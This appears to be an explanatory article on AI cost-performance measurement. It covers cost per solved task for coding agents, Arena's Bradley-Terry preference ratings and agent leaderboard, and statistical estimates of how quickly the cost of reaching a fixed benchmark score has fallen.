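The cloud-services company DoiT recommends this measure, with the cost of cleaning up undetected mistakes added on top.

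Cost per attempt and cost per solved task can rank the same systems differently. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Sonnet 4 cost less per attempt with CORE-Agent ($1.12) than with Claude Code ($1.46), but more per solved task ($3.87 versus $3.12). The scores imply 45 tasks, of which CORE-Agent solved 13 and Claude Code solved 21.

An agent can have a low cost per solved task and still fail most tasks. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.39 per solved task and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at high effort cost $12.89, but Gemini solved only 12 of the 50 tasks, while Sonnet solved 36. A frontier therefore needs to show cost and score on separate axes, because dividing one by the other hides the share of tasks solved. On boards that give partial credit, the score is no longer that share, so dividing cost by score doesn't give the cost per solved task.

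The formula implies that a cheap agent can retry until it succeeds, but whether that works depends on why it failed. Suppose agent A costs $0.10 per attempt and solves 40% of 100 tasks, while agent B costs $0.50 and solves 90%. Agent A gets up to five attempts at each task and stops when it succeeds.

| Agent | Total cost | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, one attempt | $50 | 90 | $0.56 |
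| A, five attempts, failures random | $23 | 92 | $0.25 |
| A, five attempts, same 60 tasks always fail | $34 | 40 | $0.85 |

If A's failures are random, retrying A beats B on both cost and score. If A can solve only 40 of the 100 tasks, retries on the other 60 add cost without raising the score, and A costs more per solved task than B.

Real agents fall between these cases. On the Vals AI leaderboard, GPT-5 solved 84% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes but only 26% of those that would take one to four hours. A second attempt at a long task therefore has a much lower chance of success than the overall score of 69%.

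Retrying also requires a way to recognise failure. Programming tasks often come with tests, but reports and customer-service conversations usually don't. If checking each result takes $1 of someone's time, the total cost per solved task with a single attempt is $2.75 for A and $1.67 for B, so B is cheaper to use despite its higher price per attempt.

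## Preference ratings plotted against price

Arena ranks models by asking visitors to its website which of two answers they prefer. It began as Chatbot Arena, a project from the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena. People could use its ratings as a quality score to plot against token prices before ARC Prize or Artificial Analysis published costs per task.

### From votes to ratings

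A visitor writes a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models that Arena picks. The visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and only then sees the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the platform, announced a dataset of 100,000 votes. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had 9.2 million votes on 427 models for its text leaderboard alone.

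Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a single number *R*:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

The Elo system in chess uses the same curve but updates ratings after every game. Arena instead fits all the ratings together, choosing the numbers that best explain the votes. The formula converts any gap between two ratings into a win rate:

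| Rating gap | Win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 52.9% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 200 points | 76.0% |
| 400 points | 90.9% |

These win rates are easiest to read as shares of the votes that pick a winner, but many votes don't pick one. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports 19% ties and 17% "both are bad" in a log of nearly 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024.

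Ratings are logits rescaled so that about 174 points equal one logit. The starting point of the scale is arbitrary, as it is for the Epoch Capabilities Index. An example ranking in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which accompanies the company's open-source rating code, gives OpenAI's o3 a rating of 1,079. By November 2026, the unchanged model was rated above 1,300 on the text leaderboard.

Small gaps between scores can be due to chance. The confidence interval for o3 in that example runs from 1,073 to 1,086. LMArena therefore publishes each score with a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks that the confidence intervals allow.

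### What a token-price chart leaves out

The simplest chart plots rating against token price, so it leaves out how many tokens each answer uses. traeai's *Dive into the details of the Text Arena Pareto frontier* describes an Arena chart with filters for developer, licence, input and output price, and context length (how much text a model can take in at once), none of which shows answer length.

Some charts use only the input price, which can be almost irrelevant to the total cost. In April 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, with the output price rising to $3.50 when reasoning was turned on. With reasoning on, Willison asked it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The request used 11 input tokens and 6,968 output tokens and cost 2.4 cents, nearly all of it for output.

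Arena now lists both a blended token price and the median cost of a task. The blended price gives output three times the weight of input, so Claude Fable 5's prices of $10 and $50 become $40. These are some of the leading text models in November 2026:

| Model and effort | Rating | Blended price per million tokens | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 1,527 | $8 | $0.05 |
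| Gemini 4 Neon, xhigh | 1,512 | $6 | $0.08 |
| Claude Fable 5, high | 1,504 | $40 | $0.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 1,502 | $32 | $0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 1,502 | $40 | $0.46 |

Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have the same blended price, but a typical task costs more than three times as much with Fable 5.1. Their different effort settings probably explain part of this gap. Neon's tokens are cheaper than Carbon's, but its tasks cost more. Carbon therefore dominates Neon here, even though Neon ranks higher on the Intelligence Index.

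*Swearing at passwords* (2026), a blog post comparing several of these charts, favors those that use costs from task-based benchmarks over those that plot Arena ratings against token costs. Its author would use Terminal-Bench to choose a coding agent because that chart clearly shows which model and harness to buy.

### How the frontier has moved since 2023

Arena's cost chart can't show the whole history because it omits 315 of the 427 models, including the original GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5, for lack of cost data. These models still have ranks on the text leaderboard, so the November 2026 ranks can serve as a common measure for older frontiers.

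| Date and cost measure | Models on the frontier | Rank in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, token price | Llama 3 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o | 347, 328, 316, 236 |
| April 2025, token price | Gemini models at every price | 161 for Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| November 2026, median cost per task | Ten models, from Granite 4.1 8B to Gemini 4 Carbon | 294 or better, up to 1 |

The April 2025 frontier came before Arena had ratings for o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1.

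The price of models rated about as high as GPT-4 fell quickly. The first GPT-4, from March 2023, now ranks 307th on Arena. In May 2024, its input tokens cost about 120 times as much as those of Claude 3 Haiku, which ranks only 21 places lower. By November 2026, every model on Arena's cost chart ranked above the first GPT-4, including Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model listed at $0.01 per task.

Costs have also fallen near the top. On the November 2026 leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6, from early that year, has a rating of 1,503 at high effort and costs $0.07 per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash, released later that year, has a rating of 1,498 and costs about $0.01. With a five-point gap, voters would split almost evenly between the two, so the cost of that rating fell roughly sevenfold within the year. The blended token price fell by a similar factor, from $20 to $3. The best rating rose much less. Gemini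 4 Carbon is 24 points above Opus 4.6, enough to win 53% of the votes between them.

The current frontier is very flat:

| Model on the frontier | Rating | Carbon's expected win rate against it | Listed cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | — | $0.05 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 51% | $0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,498 | 54% | $0.01 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,481 | 57% | $0.01 |
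| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1,436 | 63% | $0.01 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 78% | $0.01 |

Arena rounds these costs to the cent, which hides most of the differences among the cheapest models. It describes DeepSeek V4 Flash as offering solid performance at a hundredth of Carbon's price. A user would still prefer DeepSeek's answer to Carbon's more than a third of the time.

The choice of prompts also changes the shape of the frontier. On Arena's chart for software prompts, MiMo-V2.6-Pro is 20 points behind Carbon, compared with 46 on all text prompts.

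### Why old and new ratings are hard to compare

Voters may never have compared the 2023 version of GPT-4 directly with Gemini 4 Carbon. Bradley-Terry can still compare them through chains of shared opponents, but only by assuming that one number describes each model's strength against every opponent and on every prompt. Much of a 2023 model's rating comes from the questions people asked then. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Singh and others that old comparisons stop representing current performance as prompts change and models are retired.

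Voters also change over time. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The share also rose when the same voter was compared at different times, and voters who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Controlling for the prompts' language, content and difficulty barely changed the result.

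But voters' choices between the answers were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. This supports tracking models over time with ratings, which depend on comparisons, rather than with approval rates. The evidence is weaker for 2023, when the stronger model's share fell before levelling off, though few people voted that year.

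A rating has no fixed maximum, because a new model can always beat the current leader. Ratings can still bunch together when voters can't tell good answers apart. Suppose the better of two models wins 91% of votes on hard prompts, which corresponds to a rating gap of 400 points. Both models answer easy prompts well, so voters choose at random on those. If only 20% of prompts are hard, the better model wins 58% of all votes and the gap shrinks to 57 points. Even if it won every vote on hard prompts, it would win only 60% overall, a gap of 70 points.

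Something like this may have happened in 2026, when the best rating rose by only 24 points after Opus 4.6 while the ARC-AGI-3 record went from under 1% to nearly 100%. The improvements may matter little in everyday chat, or voters may be unable to see them. Either way, a cheap model that answers ordinary questions well will look close to the best on a preference chart, even if it is much weaker on hard tasks.

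### Arena's agent leaderboard

In June 2026, Arena launched Agent Mode, in which an agent can run commands, search the web and write files for a user. Arena added cost figures and a Pareto view on 17 August, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). By then, it had analysed more than 1.7 million sessions.

This leaderboard doesn't use votes between two answers. Arena assigns a model to each session at random, without telling the user which one, and records how the session goes. The original version averaged five signals, which Arena describes:

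- whether the user marked the task as a success;
- whether praise outnumbered complaints;
- whether the user accepted the agent's corrections;
- how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command;
- whether it called tools that didn't exist.

The headline score, "net improvement", is the difference between a model and the average model:

$$\text{net improvement}(m)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(Y_k(m)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}Y_k(j)\right)$$

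Here *Y* is a model's average result on signal *k*, *K* is the number of signals and *M* is the number of models.

To measure cost, Arena divides each session into tasks, such as arranging a piece of sheet music for the violin over four turns. Later tasks cost more because the conversation is longer, and people have longer sessions with models they like. Arena counts at most the first three tasks in a session so that popular models don't look unduly expensive. A model that needs many corrections still costs more, and Arena found that some models with lower token prices cost more in practice.

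Arena's Pareto view shows the median cost by default, whereas most of the leaderboards described above use an average. A few very long tasks can raise an average a lot without changing the median, so a customer's average bill per task may be higher than Arena's figure. The view can also show the 25th and 95th percentiles.

Arena (2026) listed nine models on the frontier on 13 August. The table compares the best scores at several budgets with those on an Arena chart from about 20 October.

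| Median cost per task | 13 August 2026 | About 20 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $0.05 | +4.28% (GPT-5.6 Luna, $0.04) | −1.04% (GPT-6 Luna, $0.02) |
| Up to $0.25 | +6.74% (GLM-5.2, $0.21) | +5.13% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, $0.19) |
| Up to $1 | +8.90% (GPT-5.5, $0.97) | +13.72% (GPT-6.1 Sol, $0.75) |
| Any cost | +12.19% (Claude Opus 5, $1.78) | +20.35% (Claude Opus 5.5, $6.17) |

The average model changed over the two months, which made the cheapest agents look worse. As stronger models join, a model that stays the same falls further below the average. If GPT-5.6 Luna was still listed at $0.04 in October, its score must have dropped by more than five points, or it would have been on the frontier.

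Comparing two models on the same date cancels out the average. Between August and October, the gap between the best agent and the best one for five cents or less grew from about 8 points to 21. This suggests the expensive end advanced faster, although the size of the change depends on the budgets chosen. With a six-cent limit, the October gap would be 18 points. Users' tasks may also have become harder, because Arena let them connect their code repositories at the end of August. Some of the advance at the top came from higher spending, since the best agent in October cost more than three times as much as the best one in August.

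On 18 November, Arena changed its signals and introduced a new index, so later scores can't be added to this table. Four days later, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) listed 15 frontier entries, from GPT-6 Luna at $0.01 per task to Claude Fable 5.2 at $33.11. Fable 5.2 led by 107 points and took about an hour on a typical task. The same model at the same effort setting ranked eighth in text chat, where it cost $0.24 and Gemini 4 Carbon dominated it. A buyer who relied on one ranking for both uses would either miss the best coding agent or overpay for chat.

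Some cheap models rank very differently depending on the task. In August, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash each ranked more than twenty places lower for Chat than for Code.

### Style, length and selective submission

Critics of preference ratings argue that voters reward long or attractively formatted answers as well as correct ones. Arena's main response is style control, which adds the differences in style to the Bradley-Terry model:

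$$\ln\frac{P(A\text{ beats }B)}{P(B\text{ beats }A)}=\frac{R_A-R_B}{174}+\gamma\,(z_A-z_B)$$

Here *z* measures a feature such as length, and *γ* is its estimated effect on votes. The ratings then describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. This adjustment can overcorrect, because a longer answer sometimes wins by including something useful. In July, Arena (2026) launched a separate leaderboard that also accounts for whether answers are factually correct.

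When voters prefer long answers, a model can gain votes by writing twice as much. If the horizontal axis shows token price, the extra length doesn't move the model to the right, so the chart favours wordy models, including cheap ones whose extra tokens cost little. If the axis shows cost per task, the extra length also raises the model's cost. The increase in dollars is larger for expensive models, but on a logarithmic axis, doubling the output moves any model about the same distance to the right.

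Selective submission is harder to correct for. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by researchers from Cohere Labs, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere, objected that some developers could test many private variants and publish only the best (discussed in Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). If ten variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 15 points too high on average. Fresh votes after release would reduce this error, but they wouldn't remove any advantage from choosing the variant that best suits Arena's voters.

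A test version of a model can perform very differently from the released one, as with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In the *Arena-Rank* example, an experimental version of Maverick is between Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked 158th and 161st in November 2026. The released version ranked 260th that month.

Arena's *FAQ* defends testing under codenames as a way to let the public influence models that companies would otherwise compare in private. It explains that a variant's score appears on the public leaderboard only if the company releases that variant and it meets Arena's policy. This rule addresses companies substituting one model for another, but not the advantage they gain from testing many variants.

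That advantage goes to developers with the resources to train and test many variants. It could raise ratings at the top of the frontier relative to those of cheap open-weight models from small teams. Cheap models from Google, OpenAI or Meta are probably less disadvantaged, because these companies can test variants of their small models too.

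## Statistical estimates of the falling cost of a fixed score

Most of the cost drops reported so far come from comparing two models, such as the 54-fold drop between the o3 preview and Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-1. The size of the drop depends heavily on which two models are chosen. Since 2024, several research groups have used data on many models to estimate how fast the cost of a fixed score falls. Their estimates range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, partly because the groups price different things.

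Researchers also report the rate of decline in different units. A fall of 47% per quarter leaves 53% of the cost after three months and 0.53⁴, or about 8%, after a year, roughly a 13-fold fall. Economists often report the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the price. A fall of *r* in that logarithm divides the price by *eʳ*. The table converts some of the rates below.

| Yearly fall | Fall in logs | Cost halves about every |
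|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 0.51 | 16 months |
| 5.3-fold | 1.67 | 5 months |
| 13-fold | 2.56 | 3.2 months |
| 50-fold | 3.91 | 2.1 months |
| 900-fold | 6.80 | 1.2 months |

### Estimates from token prices

The earliest estimates tracked token prices. In November 2024, Guido Appenzeller of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz informally estimated in *Welcome to LLMflation* that the price of a given level of performance fell about tenfold a year. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 gives an example of a faster decline. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, the price of matching GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year.

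Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI published a more detailed study in 2025, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. They set score thresholds on several benchmarks and tracked the token price of the cheapest model above each one. The comparison covers April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Prices fell by a median of 50-fold a year, with declines ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the threshold.

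A smaller price drop over a few months can produce a rate of several hundred-fold a year. If a second model reaches the same score three months after the first at a fifth of the price, the yearly rate is 5⁴, or 625-fold. Few models clear a high threshold soon after the first one does, so a single cheap release can determine the result. Gundlach and colleagues later had data on almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

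Token prices also don't reflect changes in how many tokens a model generates. Suppose the token price at a given score falls 20-fold, but the cheapest model that reaches that score now generates eight times as many tokens, as o1 did compared with GPT-4o. The cost of reaching that score has then fallen only 2.5-fold.

### Cost-of-pass

In *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues measured the cost of a correct answer instead of the cost of a token. Cost-of-pass is a model's average cost per attempt divided by its success rate, *c*/*p*, which is the cost per solved task defined earlier for coding agents. Gundlach and colleagues report that Erol's team found cost-of-pass fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 3.2-fold a year on AIME 2024, a harder mathematics contest.

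A fall in cost-of-pass isn't the same as a fall in the cost of a fixed score. These three models are invented:

| Model | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost-of-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, released first | $0.02 | 10% | $0.20 |
| B, released second | $0.08 | 80% | $0.10 |
| C, released third | $0.002 | 10% | $0.02 |

B is the first model to score 80%, but it only halves the lowest cost-of-pass. C then cuts the lowest cost-of-pass to a fifth, but a score of 80% still costs $0.08. Greater ability has a limited effect on cost-of-pass, because raising the success rate from 10% to 80% can lower it by a factor of eight at most. The measure suits a user who can recognise a wrong answer and try again, but C does not help a user who needs 80% of answers to be right the first time.

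### A regression on the cost of whole benchmarks

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the cost of running a whole benchmark on each model by multiplying token prices by the token counts Epoch AI had recorded when it tested the models. They took the prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and used the cheapest provider for each model.

The three benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), OTIS Mock AIME (practice problems for the AIME contest) and SWE-bench Verified. If a model's price changed, the researchers entered it again at the new price, so the 93 models tested on GPQA Diamond gave 138 data points. SWE-bench Verified had only 21 points from 19 models. The researchers excluded free models, which they took to be promotional offers, and price rises, which usually happened because a cheap host had stopped offering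 an old model. Excluding the rises makes the measured fall in price somewhat faster.

For each benchmark, they fitted this equation:

$$\ln(\text{cost}_{it})=\beta_0+\beta_1\ln\!\left(\frac{s_i}{1-s_i}\right)+\beta_2 t+\varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *s* is model *i*'s score, *t* is time in years and *ε* is the error term. The second term accounts for better models costing more, so *β*₂ gives the yearly change in log cost between models with the same score. For GPQA Diamond, *β*₂ is about −1.67, so the cost of a given score falls by a factor of *e* to the power 1.67, or 5.3, each year.

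The main results use only models on the frontier, leaving out any that an earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The brackets give 90% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, frontier models | Data points | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 53 | 3.8-fold (2.1 to 6.8) |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 42 | 7.0-fold (3.7 to 13.2) |
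| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | 13 | 1.6-fold (0.4 to 6.9) |

A factor below 1 would mean that costs rose, so the SWE-bench Verified result is compatible with anything from a rise of almost half to a 32-fold fall. The result is also weaker because caching makes up much of the cost of an agent's run, and the researchers had no past cache prices, so they applied current ones to the whole period.

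The intervals for the other two benchmarks may also be too narrow. The regression treats the errors as independent, but two data points for the same model at different prices share the same score and token count.

Costs fell more slowly when the sample included models off the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers often aim for something other than a cheap benchmark score, such as speed. The frontier figures apply to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, which few buyers do.

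The equation has one *β*₂ per benchmark, so it assumes that the cost on each benchmark fell at a constant rate over the period and can't show whether the fall sped up.

### Hardware, competition and algorithms

The cost of reaching a given score can fall because chips improve, providers accept smaller profits, or models need less computation. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes by comparing price declines among all models with those among open-weight models. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should already keep its price close to the cost of running it. If prices fall faster among all models than among open-weight ones, the difference may come from shrinking profit margins on closed models.

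For hardware, they used an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of computing performance falls 30% a year, a factor of 1.43 (1/0.7). They attributed the rest of the fall in open-weight prices to algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data, distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of a model for each token.

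Dividing their published rates for frontier models gives the following factors, which multiply to the total:

| Cause | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Total yearly fall | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The estimate for algorithms is about threefold a year on both benchmarks. The estimate for competition differs between them, which is odd because a provider charges the same price per token for science questions and mathematics problems. The two frontiers contain different models, whose profit margins could differ, but chance could explain the difference equally well. The interval for open-weight models on OTIS Mock AIME is 1.9-fold to 11.3-fold a year, which overlaps the lower part of the interval for all models.

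The threefold figure also depends on using only frontier models. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 1.2-fold a year, less than the hardware factor alone. The reason is more likely that many open-weight models were not meant to be the cheapest way to answer science questions than that algorithms became slightly worse, as the same calculation would imply.

Gundlach and colleagues compare their result with a matching number from another study, a hardware-adjusted 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025. If that gain built up over two years, it is about 1.8-fold a year, so it supports their result less strongly than the matching numbers suggest.

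### Epoch AI's thirteen-fold estimate

In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. For each score and date, they look for the lowest cost, *C*(*s*, *t*) in the earlier notation, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

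The Portuguese article *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* (Pplware) lists the study's five benchmarks: OTIS Mock AIME, the first three tiers of FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), GPQA Diamond, Chess Puzzles and Mystery Game Puzzles. A summary of the study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), reports that the cost of a fixed score fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year in games.

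Their main example comes from GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for an average of 30 cents per question, and in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. The 75% is on an adjusted scale where guessing scores zero. The questions have four options, so guessing gets 25% right, and the adjusted score is

$$s_{\text{adjusted}}=\frac{s-0.25}{1-0.25}$$

An adjusted score of 75% requires answering 81.25% of the questions correctly. At $1 per million tokens, $0.0004 pays for only 400 tokens, including the question, so Luna probably answered with little or no written reasoning.

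Roodman and Bye say the cost fell this much in just under 18 months, or about 80-fold a year. They date o3 to 31 January 2025, but OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini that day and o3 in April. Counting from April raises the rate to nearly 200-fold a year. At either rate, the example is far from typical of the study's results.

When a model first reaches a given score, the cost of achieving that score falls by 66% per quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% per quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. These are averages over the five benchmarks, and Pplware reports that only three show the fast early fall. Emberson and Roodman suggest that a company with a new capability can charge extra until rivals catch up, but they didn't test this explanation.

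In the study's results, the cost of each score falls more slowly as time passes, and the 13-fold figure is one average for the whole period. The results therefore don't support *The price of AI is crashing*, from Tom's Hardware, which described the fall as accelerating. Coarser evidence suggests a similar pace back to November 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available, but the figures before 2023 are partly extrapolated from the later trend, so they can't be used to detect a change of pace.

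The study also compares AI with older technologies. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by a factor of 1.84 a year between 2001 and 2025, and that of computing fell by a factor of 1.51 a year between 1940 and 2001. The widely quoted claim that AI is getting cheaper "four times faster" than DNA sequencing is based on the natural logs of the annual factors, 2.56 for AI and 0.61 for sequencing. Emberson and Roodman warn that the comparison is loose, because the other technologies have market prices for fairly uniform products.

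They also acknowledge that developers may train models specifically for well-known tests, and that there are several reasonable ways to average three years of data. They still consider it indisputable that the cost fell very fast. That seems right, since even in the subject with the slowest decline, the cost fell about sevenfold a year.

### High scores or new scores?

Several studies find that cost falls fastest for high scores. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA Diamond score and tracked the cheapest models in each group. Cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. They could not fit a trend well for scores between 40% and 60%, where prices dropped suddenly. They suspect that competition caused the sudden drop, because open-weight models in that range did not show it. Cottier and colleagues also found that cost fell faster at higher score levels.

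The highest scores are also the newest, and their cost may fall fastest simply because the first systems to reach them were so expensive. A faster fall does not by itself show that advanced capabilities become cheap more quickly than basic ones, though Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation or mixture-of-experts designs may help high-scoring models more.

The starting cost is likely to be high for several reasons. Developers often set records with their largest model at its highest reasoning effort, where extra spending adds little to the score, as with the o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1. The next system can therefore be much cheaper without a great breakthrough. The first system also has no competitors at that score, which lets its developer charge more. Finally, the starting cost comes from a single system, whereas later costs are the lowest among a growing number of systems, and adding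 systems would lower that minimum even if the average system had not become cheaper.

Using a fixed score threshold adds to the effect. If the best model scores 68% and the next one to beat it scores 79%, the recorded cost of reaching 75% is at first the cost of running the model that scored 79%. That recorded cost falls when cheaper models later score between 75% and 79%.

Emberson and Roodman's figures show how large the effect of age could be. If the rate of decline slows steadily from 66% per quarter when a model first reaches a score to 32% per quarter two years later, the cost falls about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. In the same calendar year, the cost of a newly reached score would therefore fall by a factor about four times as large as that of a score reached a year earlier. If the newer score was also the higher one, a table sorted by score would show high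 scores falling in cost faster, even if the level of the score had no effect.

Gundlach's 31-fold and 1.7-fold rates fit this pattern but don't prove it, because difficulty and age rise together in the data. A fairer comparison would follow each score for the same length of time after a model first reached it. It would show whether the cost of scoring 80% fell faster in the first year than the cost of scoring 40% did in its own first year. It would also help show whether costs are falling faster than they used to.

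The starting point also affects estimates of falling costs in coding. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* bases its estimate on WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, and the coding benchmark Aider Polyglot. Halving every two months is a 64-fold fall each year, far above Gundlach's 4.7-fold estimate for SWE-bench Verified and outside its interval. One example in the post starts with GPT-4 in June 2023, at about $0.60 per task, and Llama 3.3 70B later reached the same score for $0.0014, about 430 times less. GPT-4 was among the best and most expensive models of its day, so this comparison also starts near the top of the frontier.

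### Zhu's index of everything on sale

A statistical agency measuring inflation has to track more than the cheapest product at each level of quality, because people buy many others. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) therefore builds a price index from 21,024 posted token prices for 3,208 models. It measures quality on a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores, using the same kind of item-response method as Epoch AI's index.

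Zhu compared two ways of measuring the change in price. A matched-model index follows each model's own price from month to month. Suppose a model sells for $2 per million tokens all year, and a much better one enters at $2 halfway through. Neither model's price changes, so the index is flat, although buyers can now get more for their money. A hedonic index catches the improvement by estimating how price varies with capability:

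$$\ln p_{et}=\alpha+\beta\,\theta_e+\delta_t+\varepsilon_{et}$$

Here *p* is the price of listing *e* in month *t*, *θ* is the model's capability and *δ* shows how the price level changes at constant capability. Zhu refitted the equation on overlapping 13-month periods so that the estimated relation between price and capability could change over time.

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in logs, or about 7%. The hedonic index fell by 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40% (1.7-fold). The average listed price rose by 0.07 a year, but adjusting for the greater capability of the models on sale subtracts 0.58, which gives the net fall of 0.51.

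Most of the fall happened in a few months when new models arrived. Half of it came in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and nano did. From January to July 2026, the index rose by 0.05, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. The index shows no sign that token prices are falling faster, although seven months is a short time for an index that moves in steps.

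The result is sensitive to the capability scale. Zhu linked older and newer models through ten benchmarks, and six of them behaved differently for models released in different years, possibly because test questions had leaked into training data. Removing the six barely changed the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old ranks and the new. It changed the estimated fall far more:

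| How Zhu treated errors in capability | Yearly fall in logs, all ten benchmarks | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from the range of plausible values | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Correction towards typical models of the same date | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No adjustment | 0.89 | 0.38 |

A price index depends on the distances between models, which can change even when the ranking stays the same. Zhu doesn't know which treatment is right. Across all six results, the yearly fall ranges from 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold, and two of the intervals include no fall.

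Zhu also tried to measure the cost of completed tasks by multiplying each model's token price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Artificial Analysis had supplied only one token count per model, from July or August 2026, and Zhu applied it to every earlier month. These are the results with the first treatment of error:

| Months covered | Yearly change in logs | 95% interval |
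|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | +0.31 | −0.61 to +1.45 |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| March to July 2026 | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |

Two of the estimates show a rise and one shows a fall. All twelve of Zhu's per-task intervals contain zero, including those from the comparisons with matched-model prices. The paper's November 2026 revision withdraws a per-task result from the first version because the data don't establish it.

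### Which estimates conflict

These are the main results side by side:

| Study | Data | What it prices | Method | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | To November 2024 | Tokens | Models of equal performance | About 10-fold |
| Cottier and colleagues | April 2023 to March 2025 | Tokens | Cheapest model above each threshold | 9- to 900-fold, median 50-fold |
| Erol and colleagues | To early 2025 | Correct answers | Lowest cost-of-pass | 3.2-fold and 24.5-fold |
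| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Benchmark runs | Regression on frontier models | 4.7- to 11.7-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | 2023 to mid-2026 | Benchmark questions | Cheapest way to reach each score | 13-fold on average |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Tokens | Hedonic index of all listings | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu | April 2025 to July 2026 at most | Completed tasks | Hedonic index of all listings | Not established |

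Gundlach and colleagues say they found a slower fall in cost than Cottier's team because they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, started a year later, and had more models. All three reasons are plausible, and the token counts alone could explain much of the gap, so the two studies don't clearly contradict each other.

Gundlach's rates and Emberson and Roodman's are closer than they look. Both studies use OTIS Mock AIME, where Gundlach's interval of 5.3 to 25.9 includes the 16- to 19-fold falls that Epoch AI found in mathematics. The 13-fold average is just above the interval for GPQA Diamond, but that average also covers four other benchmarks. By searching through effort settings and token budgets, Emberson and Roodman may also have found cheaper ways to reach old scores. If recent models offer more of these settings, the search would make the measured fall in cost faster.

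Erol's 3.2-fold fall in cost-of-pass on AIME 2024 is below Gundlach's interval for OTIS Mock AIME. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the problems differ and cost-of-pass doesn't hold the score fixed.

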